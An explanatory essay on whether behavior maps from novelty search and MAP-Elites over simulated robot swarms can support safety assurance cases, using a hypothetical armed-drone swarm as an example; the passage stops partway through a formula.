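# Whether Mapping the Possible Behaviors of Robot Swarms Can Count as Safety Evidence Before Deployment

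## Robot swarms and the search for their possible behaviors

A robot swarm is a group of robots that act on local information without a central controller. Its collective behavior is hard to predict from the instructions each robot follows, but search algorithms can fill a map with the different behaviors a swarm produces in simulation. It is an open question whether such a map can count as safety evidence before deployment. Armed drone swarms are the hardest case because an unforeseen behavior could kill people.

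### Swarms, controllers and emergent behavior

Swarm robotics took its central idea from social insects. An ant colony has no commander, and each ant responds to what is near it, yet the colony behaves in an organized way. Each robot in a swarm likewise acts on its own sensor readings, using rules or software called a controller. In the simplest swarms, every robot runs the same controller. Because no robot directs the rest, the loss of one need not stop the group. A swarm could also let one person direct many robots, whereas today the number of operators tends to grow with the number of robots.

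A swarm designer writes rules for one robot but cares about what the group does. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, point out that no general method exists for working back from a desired group behavior to the rules that would produce it. Designers copy animals or use trial and error. Predicting group behavior from known rules is also hard.

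Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, describe a very simple robot with two wheels and one forward-facing sensor, which reads 1 when another robot is in its line of sight and 0 otherwise. The robot has no memory and does no computing. Its controller consists of four numbers, a left and a right wheel speed for each sensor reading. Each speed lies between −1 and 1, with negative speeds for reverse. The robot moves along an arc when the two speeds are unequal, and spins in place when they are equal and opposite.

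For some choices of the four numbers, a large group of these robots begins to mill, or circle around a common center. None of the four numbers represents a circle, a center or a group, and a robot that receives one bit of information can't detect that it is part of a ring. Milling is an emergent behavior, a pattern of the whole swarm that arises from interactions and isn't written in any single robot's rules. Nobody knew that robots this limited could mill until Brown and colleagues came across the behavior while searching the possible controllers, in earlier work that Mattson and Brown extended.

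Mattson and Brown describe the general problem as a function that takes a controller and an environment and returns a collective behavior. The controller can be any that a robot with given sensors, memory and motors could run, and the task is to find every behavior the function can return. Even the four-number robot has too many controllers to simulate them all, because its speeds vary continuously. Trying only 100 values for each speed would mean simulating 100⁴, or 100 million, controllers. Most of those simulations would also be wasted, because the controllers that produce interesting group behavior sit in small clusters among a great many that don't. This is why researchers are interested in search algorithms.

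### Measuring what a swarm did

A program that searches for different behaviors needs a way to measure how much two runs differ. Comparing the positions of every robot at every moment works poorly, because two runs that produce the same milling ring would differ in nearly every number if the robots started from different places. Experimenters therefore reduce each run to a behavior descriptor, a few numbers that summarize what the swarm did.

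For the one-bit robots, Brown and colleagues chose five: average speed, angular momentum, radial variance, scatter and group rotation. Two of them have simple formulas. With N robots, where robot i has position xᵢ and velocity vᵢ, the group's center is μ, and R is a fixed length that sets the scale,

average speed = (1/N) · Σ ‖vᵢ‖

scatter = (1/(R²N)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − μ‖²

Scatter is the mean squared distance from the center, divided by R². In a perfect ring of radius r, every robot is at distance r, so scatter is r²/R² and radial variance, which measures how unequal the distances are, is zero. A tight clump has scatter close to zero. Average speed distinguishes a rotating ring from a stationary one.

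These numbers describe the group, not individual robots. Gomes and colleagues built their descriptors the same way, so that the values would not depend on the number of robots. But any descriptor discards most of what happened, so two plainly different behaviors can have nearly the same numbers, which matters a great deal if one of them is dangerous.

### Novelty search

Most search algorithms in this family imitate evolution. They keep a set of candidate solutions, make randomly altered copies, and favor the copies with the highest fitness, a score for how well a candidate did its task. This approach can fail because the path to a good solution may lead through bad ones. For example, a robot that earns fitness for getting closer to the exit of a maze will drive into a dead end next to the exit and stay there.

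Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed to drop the goal altogether and favor whatever is new. Their novelty search scores a candidate by how far its behavior lies from behaviors that the search has already met:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here x is the descriptor of the new run, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbor among the stored behaviors and those of the current population, k is a fixed number chosen by the experimenter, and dist is a distance between descriptors, usually straight-line distance. Novelty is the mean distance from x to the k nearest known behaviors.

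Suppose k is 2 and the search has found two behaviors so far, with average speed and scatter of (0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6). A new run at (0.8, 0.2) lies 0.6 from the first and 0.5 from the second, so its novelty, the average of the two distances, is 0.55. A run that repeats (0.2, 0.2) lies at distances 0 and 0.5 and scores 0.25. The program breeds from the high scorers and adds any run whose novelty exceeds a set threshold to a permanent archive. As the archive grows, runs in regions that once counted as new score lower, and the search moves to other regions.

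Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search does not wander forever, because a great many controllers produce the same behavior. If the descriptor of a walking robot is the place where it ends up, all the ways of reaching that place count as one behavior, and the robot's body and the laws of physics limit the places it can reach. In their example of a two-legged robot, early candidates fall over, and the search rewards new ways of falling. Once those run out, only a candidate that stays on its feet for a while can still be new. In their maze and walking experiments, novelty search did better than the same algorithm with a goal.

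Nobody can steer such a search directly to an unexplored region, though, because the program can only alter controllers, run them and measure the behaviors that result.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not rate runs as good or bad. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) reintroduced fitness, but only to compare similar behaviors. Their algorithm is called MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Applied to a swarm, it works as follows.

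1. The user chooses the descriptors and a fitness function.
2. The user cuts the range of each descriptor into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, one compartment that covers a small range of descriptor values.
3. The program generates a batch of random controllers, simulates each one, and puts it in the cell to which its descriptors belong. If several fall into the same cell, only the fittest stays.
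4. The program picks one of the filled cells at random and makes an altered copy of the controller inside, or mixes the controllers from two cells.
5. It simulates the new controller and computes its descriptors and fitness.
6. If the cell for those descriptors is empty, the new controller goes in. If the cell already has an occupant, the fitter of the two stays and the program discards the other.

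Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the time or computing budget runs out. The search stores the behaviors it finds, arranged by their descriptors, in a behavior map. Mouret and Clune call this kind of search illumination because it reveals how high fitness can go in each region of the map. It looks for many different behaviors rather than one best solution.

The grid has to stay small because each added descriptor multiplies the number of cells. Two descriptors with ten intervals each make 100 cells, and five make 100,000. This is one reason maps tend to use only a handful of measurements.

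Mouret and Clune compared altering copies of existing controllers, as MAP-Elites does, with generating random ones. They used small neural networks that had to judge whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled the most cells of the map. Random sampling came second, ahead of a conventional evolutionary algorithm and a variant of novelty search. They suggest that random candidates may nearly all land in the same middling part of the map and miss its corners, while MAP-Elites reaches the corners in small steps, each starting from a controller that is already part of the way there. When they traced the ancestry of some of the final networks, the ancestors often came from several distant regions of the map.

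### A grid worked by hand

A simulated swarm of camera drones can serve as an example. The descriptors are average speed and scatter, both scaled from 0 to 1. The user divides each into four equal intervals, giving a grid of 16 cells. Fitness is the percentage of a search area that the cameras covered. Runs A and B come from random controllers, and runs C, D and E come from altered copies.

| Run | Average speed | Scatter | Fitness | Result |
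|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 40 | Cell empty: A stored |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 55 | Cell empty: B stored |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 35 | Same cell as A, lower fitness: C discarded |
| D | 0.85 | 0.70 | 70 | Same cell as B, higher fitness: D stored, B discarded |
| E | 0.10 | 0.90 | 20 | Cell empty: E stored |

After five runs the map looks like this:

| | Speed 0–0.25 | Speed 0.25–0.5 | Speed 0.5–0.75 | Speed 0.75–1 |
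|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scatter 0.75–1** | E, 20 | | | |
| **Scatter 0.5–0.75** | | | | D, 70 |
| **Scatter 0.25–0.5** | | | | |
| **Scatter 0–0.25** | | A, 40 | | |

Run E was the worst of the five runs at covering ground, but it was kept because no other run was both slow and widely spread. Run B was the second best at covering ground but was discarded.

Thirteen cells are empty, and the map does not show why. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because no controller can fill it or because the search failed to find one that can. A swarm that is fast on average and also tightly clumped may be physically impossible, or the program may not have found one in five tries.

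### Cells filled and QD-score

Researchers usually grade a map by two figures. The simpler one is the number of cells filled, here 3, or its share of the grid, 3/16 or about 19%. This share is called coverage, though it refers only to cells, and its definition varies. Qin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization*, divide by all the cells in the grid, whereas Mouret and Clune divide by the cells that can be filled. If physics ruled out four of the 16 cells, the same map would score 3/12, or 25%, on Mouret and Clune's definition. In practice, nobody is likely to know beforehand how many cells can be filled.

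The other figure is the QD-score, where QD stands for quality diversity, the usual name for searches that want many different behaviors and a good example of each. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define it as the sum of the best fitness in every cell:

QD-score = Σ Qᵢ, summed over all t cells

where Qᵢ is the highest fitness found in cell i, and an empty cell counts as 0. The map above scores 40 + 70 + 20 = 130.

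A grid can be full and still have a low QD-score, as happened in one of Pugh and colleagues' experiments. A simulated robot drove through a maze, and the descriptor recorded which of four compass directions it mostly faced in each fifth of its run. This gave 4⁵, or 1,024, cells. A solved maze was worth 1,000 points, so the highest possible QD-score was 1,024,000. Most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs that used this descriptor to guide the search scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although all three filled every cell. Many of their cells held robots that had never left the main dead end. A full grid doesn't measure safety either, if only because the user decides how coarse the cells are.

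### What a behavior map stores and what it leaves out

A behavior map keeps one run per cell, the one that scores highest on the user's chosen fitness function. This suits most users, because they are designing something. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues, 2020) applies MAP-Elites to a simulated drone swarm that has to watch an area, keep up a radio network and locate radio transmitters, all at once. An operator can pick from the map a behavior with the desired balance among the three tasks and switch to another as the situation changes.

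The discarded runs are a problem for someone looking for danger. If two drones collided in run C of the worked example, the map would not show it, because C covered less ground than A. The remedy is to change the fitness function so that the worst run in each cell wins. Similar searches already exist outside swarm robotics. Qin and colleagues describe a method by Mazouni and colleagues for testing trained decision-making software, in which the search favors runs where the software earns little reward, and the archive fills with different ways of failing. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page kept at the French computer science laboratory LORIA, lists several uses of MAP-Elites, including Meta's search for adversarial prompts (inputs that provoke bad answers) for its language model Llama 3.

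Neither version of the algorithm records how often a behavior occurs. If the worked example continued for another 995 runs, and every one landed in A's cell with a fitness below 40, the final map would be identical to the one above, with three cells filled and a QD-score of 130. The map does not show whether the slow-moving clump turned up twice in five runs or 997 times in a thousand. A tally would be easy to keep, but it would count how many of the controllers tried during the search ended up in each cell. Someone who fields a swarm has normally settled on one controller and needs to know how often that controller misbehaves.

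The default version of MAP-Elites cannot answer this, because it simulates each new controller only once. Real swarms are noisy, and the same controller may behave differently from one run to the next. Qin and colleagues, who counted 716 publications on quality diversity from 2015 to 2024, note that most of the methods assume a controller gives the same result every time. Researchers who allow for noise commonly run each controller several times and average the results. Engebraaten and colleagues found that a moderate number of repeats made their map more reliable with a tolerable amount of extra computation.

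Averaging repeated runs shows a designer what a controller typically does, but it can hide the exceptions a tester is looking for. Suppose a controller holds the drones together in nine runs out of ten, with a scatter of 0.10, and lets them fly apart in the tenth, with a scatter of 0.90. Its average scatter is (9 × 0.10 + 0.90)/10 = 0.18, so the program places it in the bottom row of the grid, among the tight clumps, and keeps no record of the run in which the swarm broke up. To catch that run, a tester would have to keep the result of every repeat and count the outcomes for each controller.

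## The argument that a behavior map can support a safety claim

A behavior map becomes safety evidence only when someone uses it to argue that a particular swarm is safe. Safety engineers have a standard form for such arguments, called the assurance case, and rules for what follows when part of the argument fails.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system has a property they need, such as safety. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim covers only that use. For example, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector is assumed to operate in daylight, so the car has to hand control back to a human driver when the light drops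 too low.

Regulators care about such assumptions. In September 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for aviation and nuclear power, met in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence these representatives expected included simulation alongside physical tests, and hazard analysis from early in the design. They also wanted each case to state openly its assumptions about the robot and its environment.

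An assurance case is a tree with the claim that the system is safe at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how evidence enters the tree in two steps. A "measured" claim states what the evidence is, and a "useful" claim above it states what the evidence means. For a behavior map, the measured claim might be that a search of 100,000 runs filled 60% of the cells and that no stored run contains a collision. The useful claim would be that the drones do not collide, and the step from the measured claim to this one has to be justified.

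Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the useful claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One way to express the comparison is Good's confirmation measure:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

Here E is the evidence, C is the useful claim, and ¬C is its negation. A strongly positive value means the evidence supports the claim, a value near zero means it does not, and a strongly negative value means it contradicts the claim. Engineers can make the comparison informally, without numbers.

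A defeater is a reason that, if true, would cast doubt on a step in an assurance case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which could be defeated by unexpected wind shear or turbulence at higher altitudes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a gap between sound evidence and the conclusion. A map that shows no collisions would be undermined if the simulated drones could fly through one another. The conclusion drawn from the map would be undercut if the search kept only the best run in each cell, because the collisions may have been in the runs it discarded.

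In the system that Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby describe, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on several others is true only if all of them are true. If any of them is unsupported, even because of an uninvestigated doubt, the claim is unsupported too. This does not make the claim false, because a machine can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rules to advanced AI models and treats a case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

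### AERoS and the cloakroom swarm

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that international standards for service and industrial robots cover individual machines but not the safety of a swarm's emergent behavior. It therefore adapts AMLAS, the process that Hawkins and colleagues wrote for components trained by machine learning. AERoS applies the six stages of AMLAS to emergent behavior, whether people wrote the robots' rules by hand, copied them from nature or evolved them. At each stage, the development team writes part of the safety argument, and the six parts together make up the assurance case.

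1. Scoping. The team identifies the hazards of the whole swarm and sets safety requirements for it.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns these into measurable limits and checks them by expert review and simulation.
3. Data management. The team decides which environments, faults and measurements the tests will use, and how often to repeat each test.
4. Modeling emergent behavior. The team designs or evolves the rules for the individual robots and tests whether the swarm does its job.
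5. Verification. The team checks the swarm against the limits from stage 2.
6. Deployment. The team puts the controller on the real robots, records the errors it expects from the remaining gap between tests and everyday use, and tests again in realistic scenarios.

The case study is a swarm that runs a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 attendees. The robots collect jackets, store them in small boxes and bring them back. One hazard is that the swarm blocks a critical path. Under the limits from stage 2, the swarm must have fewer than one collision above 0.5 meters per second in a day of faultless operation, and a robot within three meters of an attendee must travel at less than 0.25 meters per second. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be standing still outside the delivery site. Other limits apply when robots break down. For example, if half the robots have motor faults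 that affect half their wheels, the increase in high-impact collisions must stay below 0.1%.

At the verification stage, the kind of evidence depends on the requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend physical or simulated tests for the motor faults, because the motion of a robot with a bad wheel is hard to model formally. For the limit on stationary robots, they prefer a probabilistic model of the swarm, which an analyst can use to work out how long robots stay in each state. They also suggest monitors that flag a robot that has stood still too long. The results go into a verification log, which the team can use as evidence in the assurance case. The team also has to write test scenarios, such as a room where piled-up boxes form an obstacle. Good scenarios should find defects effectively without requiring too many tests.

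Behavior maps aren't among the kinds of evidence that AERoS names, although an illumination search could plausibly help generate those scenarios. AERoS also doesn't contain a finished assurance case. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate its stages with examples from the cloakroom and leave a worked example of the whole process to future work. A reader has to look outside swarm robotics for a finished case, such as the one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which covers the machine learning part of an emergency brake that stops a car for pedestrians. That case follows AMLAS, a process that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

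Nobody appears to have published an assurance case that uses a behavior map as evidence. A team writing the first one would find some demanding requirements in AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues require verification evidence to cover the relevant ways in which conditions can vary, including in combination. They also require evidence that the test platform is representative of the real one, and sufficient confidence that a simulator represents the real operating environment. But they don't develop the argument that a test platform is representative, so the team would have to construct it.

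### Why a map might help

A behavior map could support a safety claim by revealing behaviors that people would not predict. Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, observe that many emergent behaviors are counterintuitive and unexpected, even when someone has chosen each robot's rules carefully. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, add that researchers and practitioners can't yet fully explore what a swarm might do. Both groups search for behaviors to understand swarms and find useful ones, and neither offers the results as proof of safety.

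*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm, in the hope of finding risks early enough in the design to reduce them. One question is whether the swarm's emergent behavior can physically harm people, animals or the environment. Another is whether malicious actors can subvert it. The checklist gives no method for answering either question.

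Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, build on the checklist. They note that an emergent property in a conventional machine is a bug that engineers must fix, whereas swarm designers want emergence. Swarm engineers therefore have to tell harmful emergent behavior from useful emergent behavior, rather than remove everything that nobody wrote into the rules. As an example of harmful behavior, Winfield and colleagues imagine courier robots gathering on a road or at a hospital entrance and blocking it. They recommend simulation trials, trials with real robots, and a formal risk assessment by engineers and members of the public. The assessment depends on people imagining what could go wrong, and Winfield and colleagues concede that it is subjective and may not expose every risk.

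An illumination search depends less on someone imagining a behavior in advance. A search found milling in one-bit robots without anyone having to imagine it first, and a search could find a harmful behavior the same way. This is the best reason to make a behavior map part of safety work, but it does not justify relying on a search that finds no harmful behavior. Other researchers want to know how often a behavior occurs, which a map does not record. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* describes using many simulated runs and statistics to estimate the likelihood of emergent behaviors in safety-critical systems.

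### A swarm of twenty armed drones

A hypothetical swarm makes the argument easier to test. Twenty armed drones search a bounded area for military targets. Every drone runs the same controller and reacts to its own sensors and to radio messages from its neighbors. An operator can recall the swarm at any time. Four hazards matter:

- drones leave the area;
- drones mass on a decoy, an object that an opponent has made to look like a target;
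- drones strike friendly drones;
- drones continue the search after the recall.

Before deployment, a tester runs an illumination search on the swarm in simulation to map its behaviors. She might use the map to support either of two claims. The finding claim is that the swarm can do a particular dangerous thing. The absence claim is that the swarm is safe enough because the search found nothing dangerous.

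### Finding a danger

The finding claim needs one reproducible run. Suppose the map contains a run in which four drones cross the boundary, and they cross again when the tester replays it with the same starting positions and random numbers. She can then fly the same scenario with real drones and dummy weapons. If the real drones also cross, the claim is established, even if most of the map's cells are empty or the search skipped bad weather. If they stay inside, she has lost some time but may have found a flaw in the simulator.

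In an assurance case, the boundary crossing is a rebutting defeater against the claim that the swarm stays in its area. The developers then have to change the system or the case. They could alter the controller or add runtime assurance, a separate monitor that watches the swarm during operation and forces a safe action when a drone nears the edge.

Good's measure shows that the same search can give strong evidence of danger when it finds a hazard but almost no evidence of safety when it finds nothing. Suppose a search would find a hazard 30% of the time if the swarm had it, and a simulator bug would make the hazard appear 0.3% of the time if the swarm did not. When the hazard turns up, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.3/0.003 = 100, and its base-10 logarithm is 2. When nothing turns up, the ratio is 0.997/0.7, or about 1.42, and its logarithm is 0.15. For a clean result to count as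 heavily as a discovery does here, the search would have to find the hazard about 99% of the time if the swarm had it.

### Five premises for the absence claim

To get from a clean map to a safe swarm, the tester needs five premises.

1. The same-swarm premise: the swarm in the search is the swarm in the field.
2. The descriptor premise: the behavior descriptors register the dangers.
3. The search premise: the search found what was there.
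4. The simulator premise: the simulator is faithful to the real drones.
5. The conditions premise: the conditions in the search include those that the swarm meets in service.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. Suppose the fielded swarm would one day strike a friendly drone. The search included the conditions of that day, by the conditions premise. It also used the same swarm in a faithful simulator, so the strike could happen in simulation too. The search found the behaviors that were possible in simulation, including the strike. The descriptors register strikes, so the map would show it. The map shows no strikes, so the fielded swarm won't strike friendly drones.

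This argument covers only the hazards the tester listed. It also fails if any one of its five premises is false. A separate story for each premise shows how.

The premise that the mapped swarm is the same as the deployed one is easy to violate. For example, engineers might update the software after making the map, so that drones that lose radio contact continue their mission instead of flying home. Some drones might then miss the recall and keep searching, which never happened with the old version. A more basic problem is that the search used to make a map usually varies the controller. If it tries 50,000 controllers, a map with no unsafe behavior describes 50,000 possible swarms, and the one that goes into service may not be among them. The tester should keep the controller fixed and vary something else, such as starting positions, decoys or broken drones. MAP-Elites can do this by storing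 a scenario in each cell instead of a controller.

The descriptor premise can fail if, for example, the tester measures only average speed and scatter. Fifteen drones circling a decoy can have the same speed and scatter as fifteen circling a real target. The search may encounter the dangerous behavior many times without the map showing anything wrong. No descriptor can avoid this problem entirely because a swarm has infinitely many possible behaviors, as *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) explains.

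Even with the right descriptors, a search can miss a dangerous behavior. The twenty drones might strike a friendly drone only when it approaches from behind while two neighbors are out of radio range, and the simulated runs might never include that combination. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown, 2023) found evidence that the usual method, novelty search followed by automatic grouping of the results, misses many interesting behaviors even in swarms of very simple robots.

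The simulator premise fails if the simulated radios never lose a message and the real ones do. A real drone might then lose track of its neighbors and drift out of the area, which no simulated drone would do. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues found that behaviors discovered in a simulator that nobody had tuned to the real robots were much less likely to work on those robots. That result concerns behaviors that exist in simulation but fail in reality. The absence claim is wrong in the opposite case, when real drones have a behavior that simulated ones lack, and testers cannot find such a behavior by testing the mapped behaviors on real drones.

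Whether the conditions premise holds depends partly on what other people do. If the search used at most three decoys at a time, an opponent can put out ten in a row, and the drones may mass on them in a way they never did with three. This can happen even if the controller, the descriptors, the search and the simulator have no faults.

In each story the map shows no hazard although the swarm is dangerous. If a failed premise would hide a hazard completely, the search finds nothing whether or not the swarm has that hazard. P(E | C) and P(E | ¬C) are then equal, so Good's measure, the logarithm of their ratio, is 0. Under the rules that Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby set out, the claim that the swarm is free of the hazard is then unsupported, though not shown to be false. The tester knows no more about the hazard than she did before the search.

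In practice she will have some doubt about each premise, and the doubts add up. If she is 90% confident in each of the five, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But the failures may well be related, since a team that builds a careless simulator may also choose its conditions carelessly. Without knowing how they are related, she can say only that the chance is between 50% and 90%. To be sure that it is at least 99%, she has to keep the sum of the five doubts to 1%, or 0.2% per premise if she divides it evenly.

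## What behavior searches have found in swarms

Published searches have found swarm behavior that nobody predicted, and some of it would be dangerous in a real swarm. The dangerous cases come almost entirely from searches that kept the controller fixed and varied the conditions around it. The searches that produced the longest lists of emergent behaviors varied the controller instead, so nobody will ever field most of the swarms they describe.

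### Searches that vary the controller

Brown and colleagues, who discovered milling in one-bit robots, simulated 30 of them in a square arena 50 robot diameters wide. They ran novelty search for 100 generations of 100 controllers and kept every result. The most novel controllers carried over from one generation to the next, so the archive held 8,020 entries instead of 10,000. That was too many to watch one by one, so they used a clustering program to sort the runs into groups with similar descriptors, then watched one typical run from each group.

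Brown and colleagues recognized five emergent behaviors. Other researchers had already seen two of them in one-bit robots: aggregation, in which the robots gather in a clump, and cyclic pursuit, in which they form an evenly spaced, revolving circle. Dispersal, wall following and milling were new for such simple robots. When the team applied a different clustering method to the same archive, it identified several versions of cyclic pursuit but missed milling, although the archive still contained milling runs.

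Brown and colleagues, working at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, did not compare their search with random search, and none of their five descriptors measures collisions or any other harm. Some of the behaviors also depend on details of the simulated arena, such as frictionless walls that let the robots slide along them. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) could not get eight real robots to follow walls or mill, and their searches found neither behavior after they adjusted the simulator to match the robots.

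Mattson and colleagues extended the search to mixed swarms, in which some robots run one controller and the rest run another. For one-bit robots, the two controllers together have eight wheel speeds. Even with 21 possible values for each speed and only five ratios between the two groups, a swarm of 24 robots has 21⁸ × 5, or about 189 billion, configurations. Each search simulated 5,000 of them, about one in 38 million. Across all their experiments, they found 23 behaviors, 18 of them new for robots of this type.

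Novelty search did not clearly beat random sampling. Mattson and colleagues also simulated 5,000 random configurations, clustered them in the same way, and counted the distinct behaviors among the 20 typical runs that the program returned. Depending on the descriptors and the clustering method, novelty search averaged between 4 and 8.67 distinct behaviors, and random sampling between 5.67 and 8.67. Novelty search found more behaviors than random sampling with Brown and colleagues' hand-made descriptors, but fewer with descriptors from an image-recognition network not trained on swarms. Results were mixed with Mattson and Brown's descriptors, which were learned partly from human labels. One behavior, in which some robots follow the walls while others stay in the middle, appeared only once in all the automatic searches, and random sampling found it.

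Adding a person to the search helped much more. In each of 50 generations, the program showed a person the three most novel runs, and the person saved any that looked interesting. This method found 16.66 behaviors on average, whereas a person who looked through 150 random runs saved about 12. The researchers did the choosing, so outsiders might have chosen differently. Even this method, their best, missed about six of the 23 known behaviors in an average search.

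Two of the 23 behaviors resemble hostile maneuvers. In one, which Mattson and colleagues call containment, some robots fence in others that are dispersing. In the other, called snake, a line of robots chases one or more others. Nobody scored either behavior for harm.

Saving only interesting runs may discard the ones a safety engineer needs. Mattson and colleagues labeled runs without a coherent pattern "random." In later work with real robots, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues used the same label for robots that crash into walls or don't move. They gave this label to half of the 60 controllers they examined and left those controllers out of the physical tests.

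Engebraaten and colleagues, some of them from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, simulated a swarm closer to one a military might use. Each drone responds to eight inputs, including the distances to its six nearest neighbors. The three descriptors measured the swarm's three tasks: how often the drones visited each part of the area, how much ground the largest connected radio group covered, and how much the estimates of a transmitter's position varied. The map had 10,000 cells (10 × 100 × 10). Each search tried 40,000 controllers, running each one five times, and filled an average of 2,031 cells.

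Fitness in this map rewarded gentle motion, which saves battery power and avoids sudden acceleration. Neither the fitness nor the descriptors accounted for collisions, so a gentle collision between drones would not have lowered fitness. The study did not compare its results with random search or hand-made controllers.

Many of the stored controllers also got their cells by luck. Engebraaten and colleagues took finished maps, ran every stored controller 100 more times, and re-sorted them by their average results. A map built with one run per controller shrank from 2,937 filled cells to 700, and a map built with five runs per controller shrank from 1,957 to 724. MAP-Elites keeps whichever result looks best, so a controller with erratic results can be stored in a cell it would not normally reach, which makes the map wrong about that controller's usual behavior.

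### Searches that vary the conditions

In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) kept one flocking algorithm fixed and evolved the obstacles it faced. Ten simulated robots had to cross a 6 by 6 meter room together, from one corner to the opposite one. Each test was a layout of six obstacles. The search changed their positions, sizes and angles, favoring layouts in which the swarm did worst.

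"Worst" combined two measurements. One was how well the robots' headings agreed, from 0 for complete disorder to 1 for perfect alignment. The other was the entropy of the swarm's clusters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the robots in cluster i. If all ten robots stay together, H is 0. If they split into groups of seven and three, it is 0.88, and if they split five and five, it is 1. A swarm that never reached the far corner counted as a total failure.

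Wei and colleagues sorted the splits into 20 types, according to how the breakaway group's speed and direction differed from those of the rest. They then ran 8,000 simulations with evolved layouts and 8,000 with random ones. The evolved layouts produced 17 of the 20 types, including all 9 that the random layouts produced. The swarm was fairly easy to split, since its flocking algorithm extended one that could not always hold a swarm together even without obstacles. Wei and colleagues also ignored collisions, assuming that the robots would survive them. A split does little harm in a laboratory, but a group that broke away from the twenty armed drones might fly out of its area or out of reach of the recall signal.

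In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues looked for failures in four published drone-swarm algorithms, with swarms of 4 to 15 drones. They disturbed each simulated swarm from outside during 24 hours of testing, and counted a mission as failed if a drone crashed or the mission took more than twice its usual time. Their program favored new behavior, as novelty search does. It found 42 flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers acknowledged.

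One of these flaws closely resembles the boundary crossing in the armed-swarm example. Drones that had run out of tasks wandered off the map because nothing in the algorithm kept them with the swarm. The remaining drones then waited for them, which delayed the mission.

Search results can depend as much on the search tool as on the swarm. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) tested two swarm algorithms under GPS spoofing. Their first tool found failures such as collisions in 48.8% of cases for one algorithm and in none for the other. Their improved tool found them in 60.2% of cases for one algorithm and 86.5% for the other. A tester with only the first tool could have concluded that one of the algorithms was immune to spoofing.

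None of these studies used MAP-Elites. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) did, on a team of software soccer players called TiZero. Its developers had trained it for 45 days, and the study did not change it. TiZero isn't strictly a swarm, because each player receives information about the whole field, but each player does decide for itself. The search varied the starting positions of the players and the ball. Each cell of the map paired one of 160 ball positions with one of 51 other teams, most of them earlier versions of TiZero.

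The fitness of a starting position was TiZero's regret, a measure of how much better another team would have done there:

regret = V(other team, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the first-named team's result against the second: 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. If the other team scores from a certain position, but TiZero concedes from the same position against a copy of itself, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2.

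On random starting positions the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was better than all the other teams. A tester who relied on random positions would have thought TiZero was sound. But the search found positions all over the field where TiZero did badly, and in about 90% of them a weaker team did better. TiZero sometimes shot at its own goal for no apparent reason, and it often passed to players who were clearly offside.

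### One controller and many conditions

Searches over conditions have thus produced real evidence for the finding claim, while searches over controllers have mostly produced evidence that swarms can do surprising things. The difference follows from what each search holds fixed. Let Φ(c, e) be the behavior that controller c produces under conditions e. A search over controllers keeps the conditions at some e₀ and collects

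Φ(c₁, e₀), Φ(c₂, e₀), Φ(c₃, e₀), …

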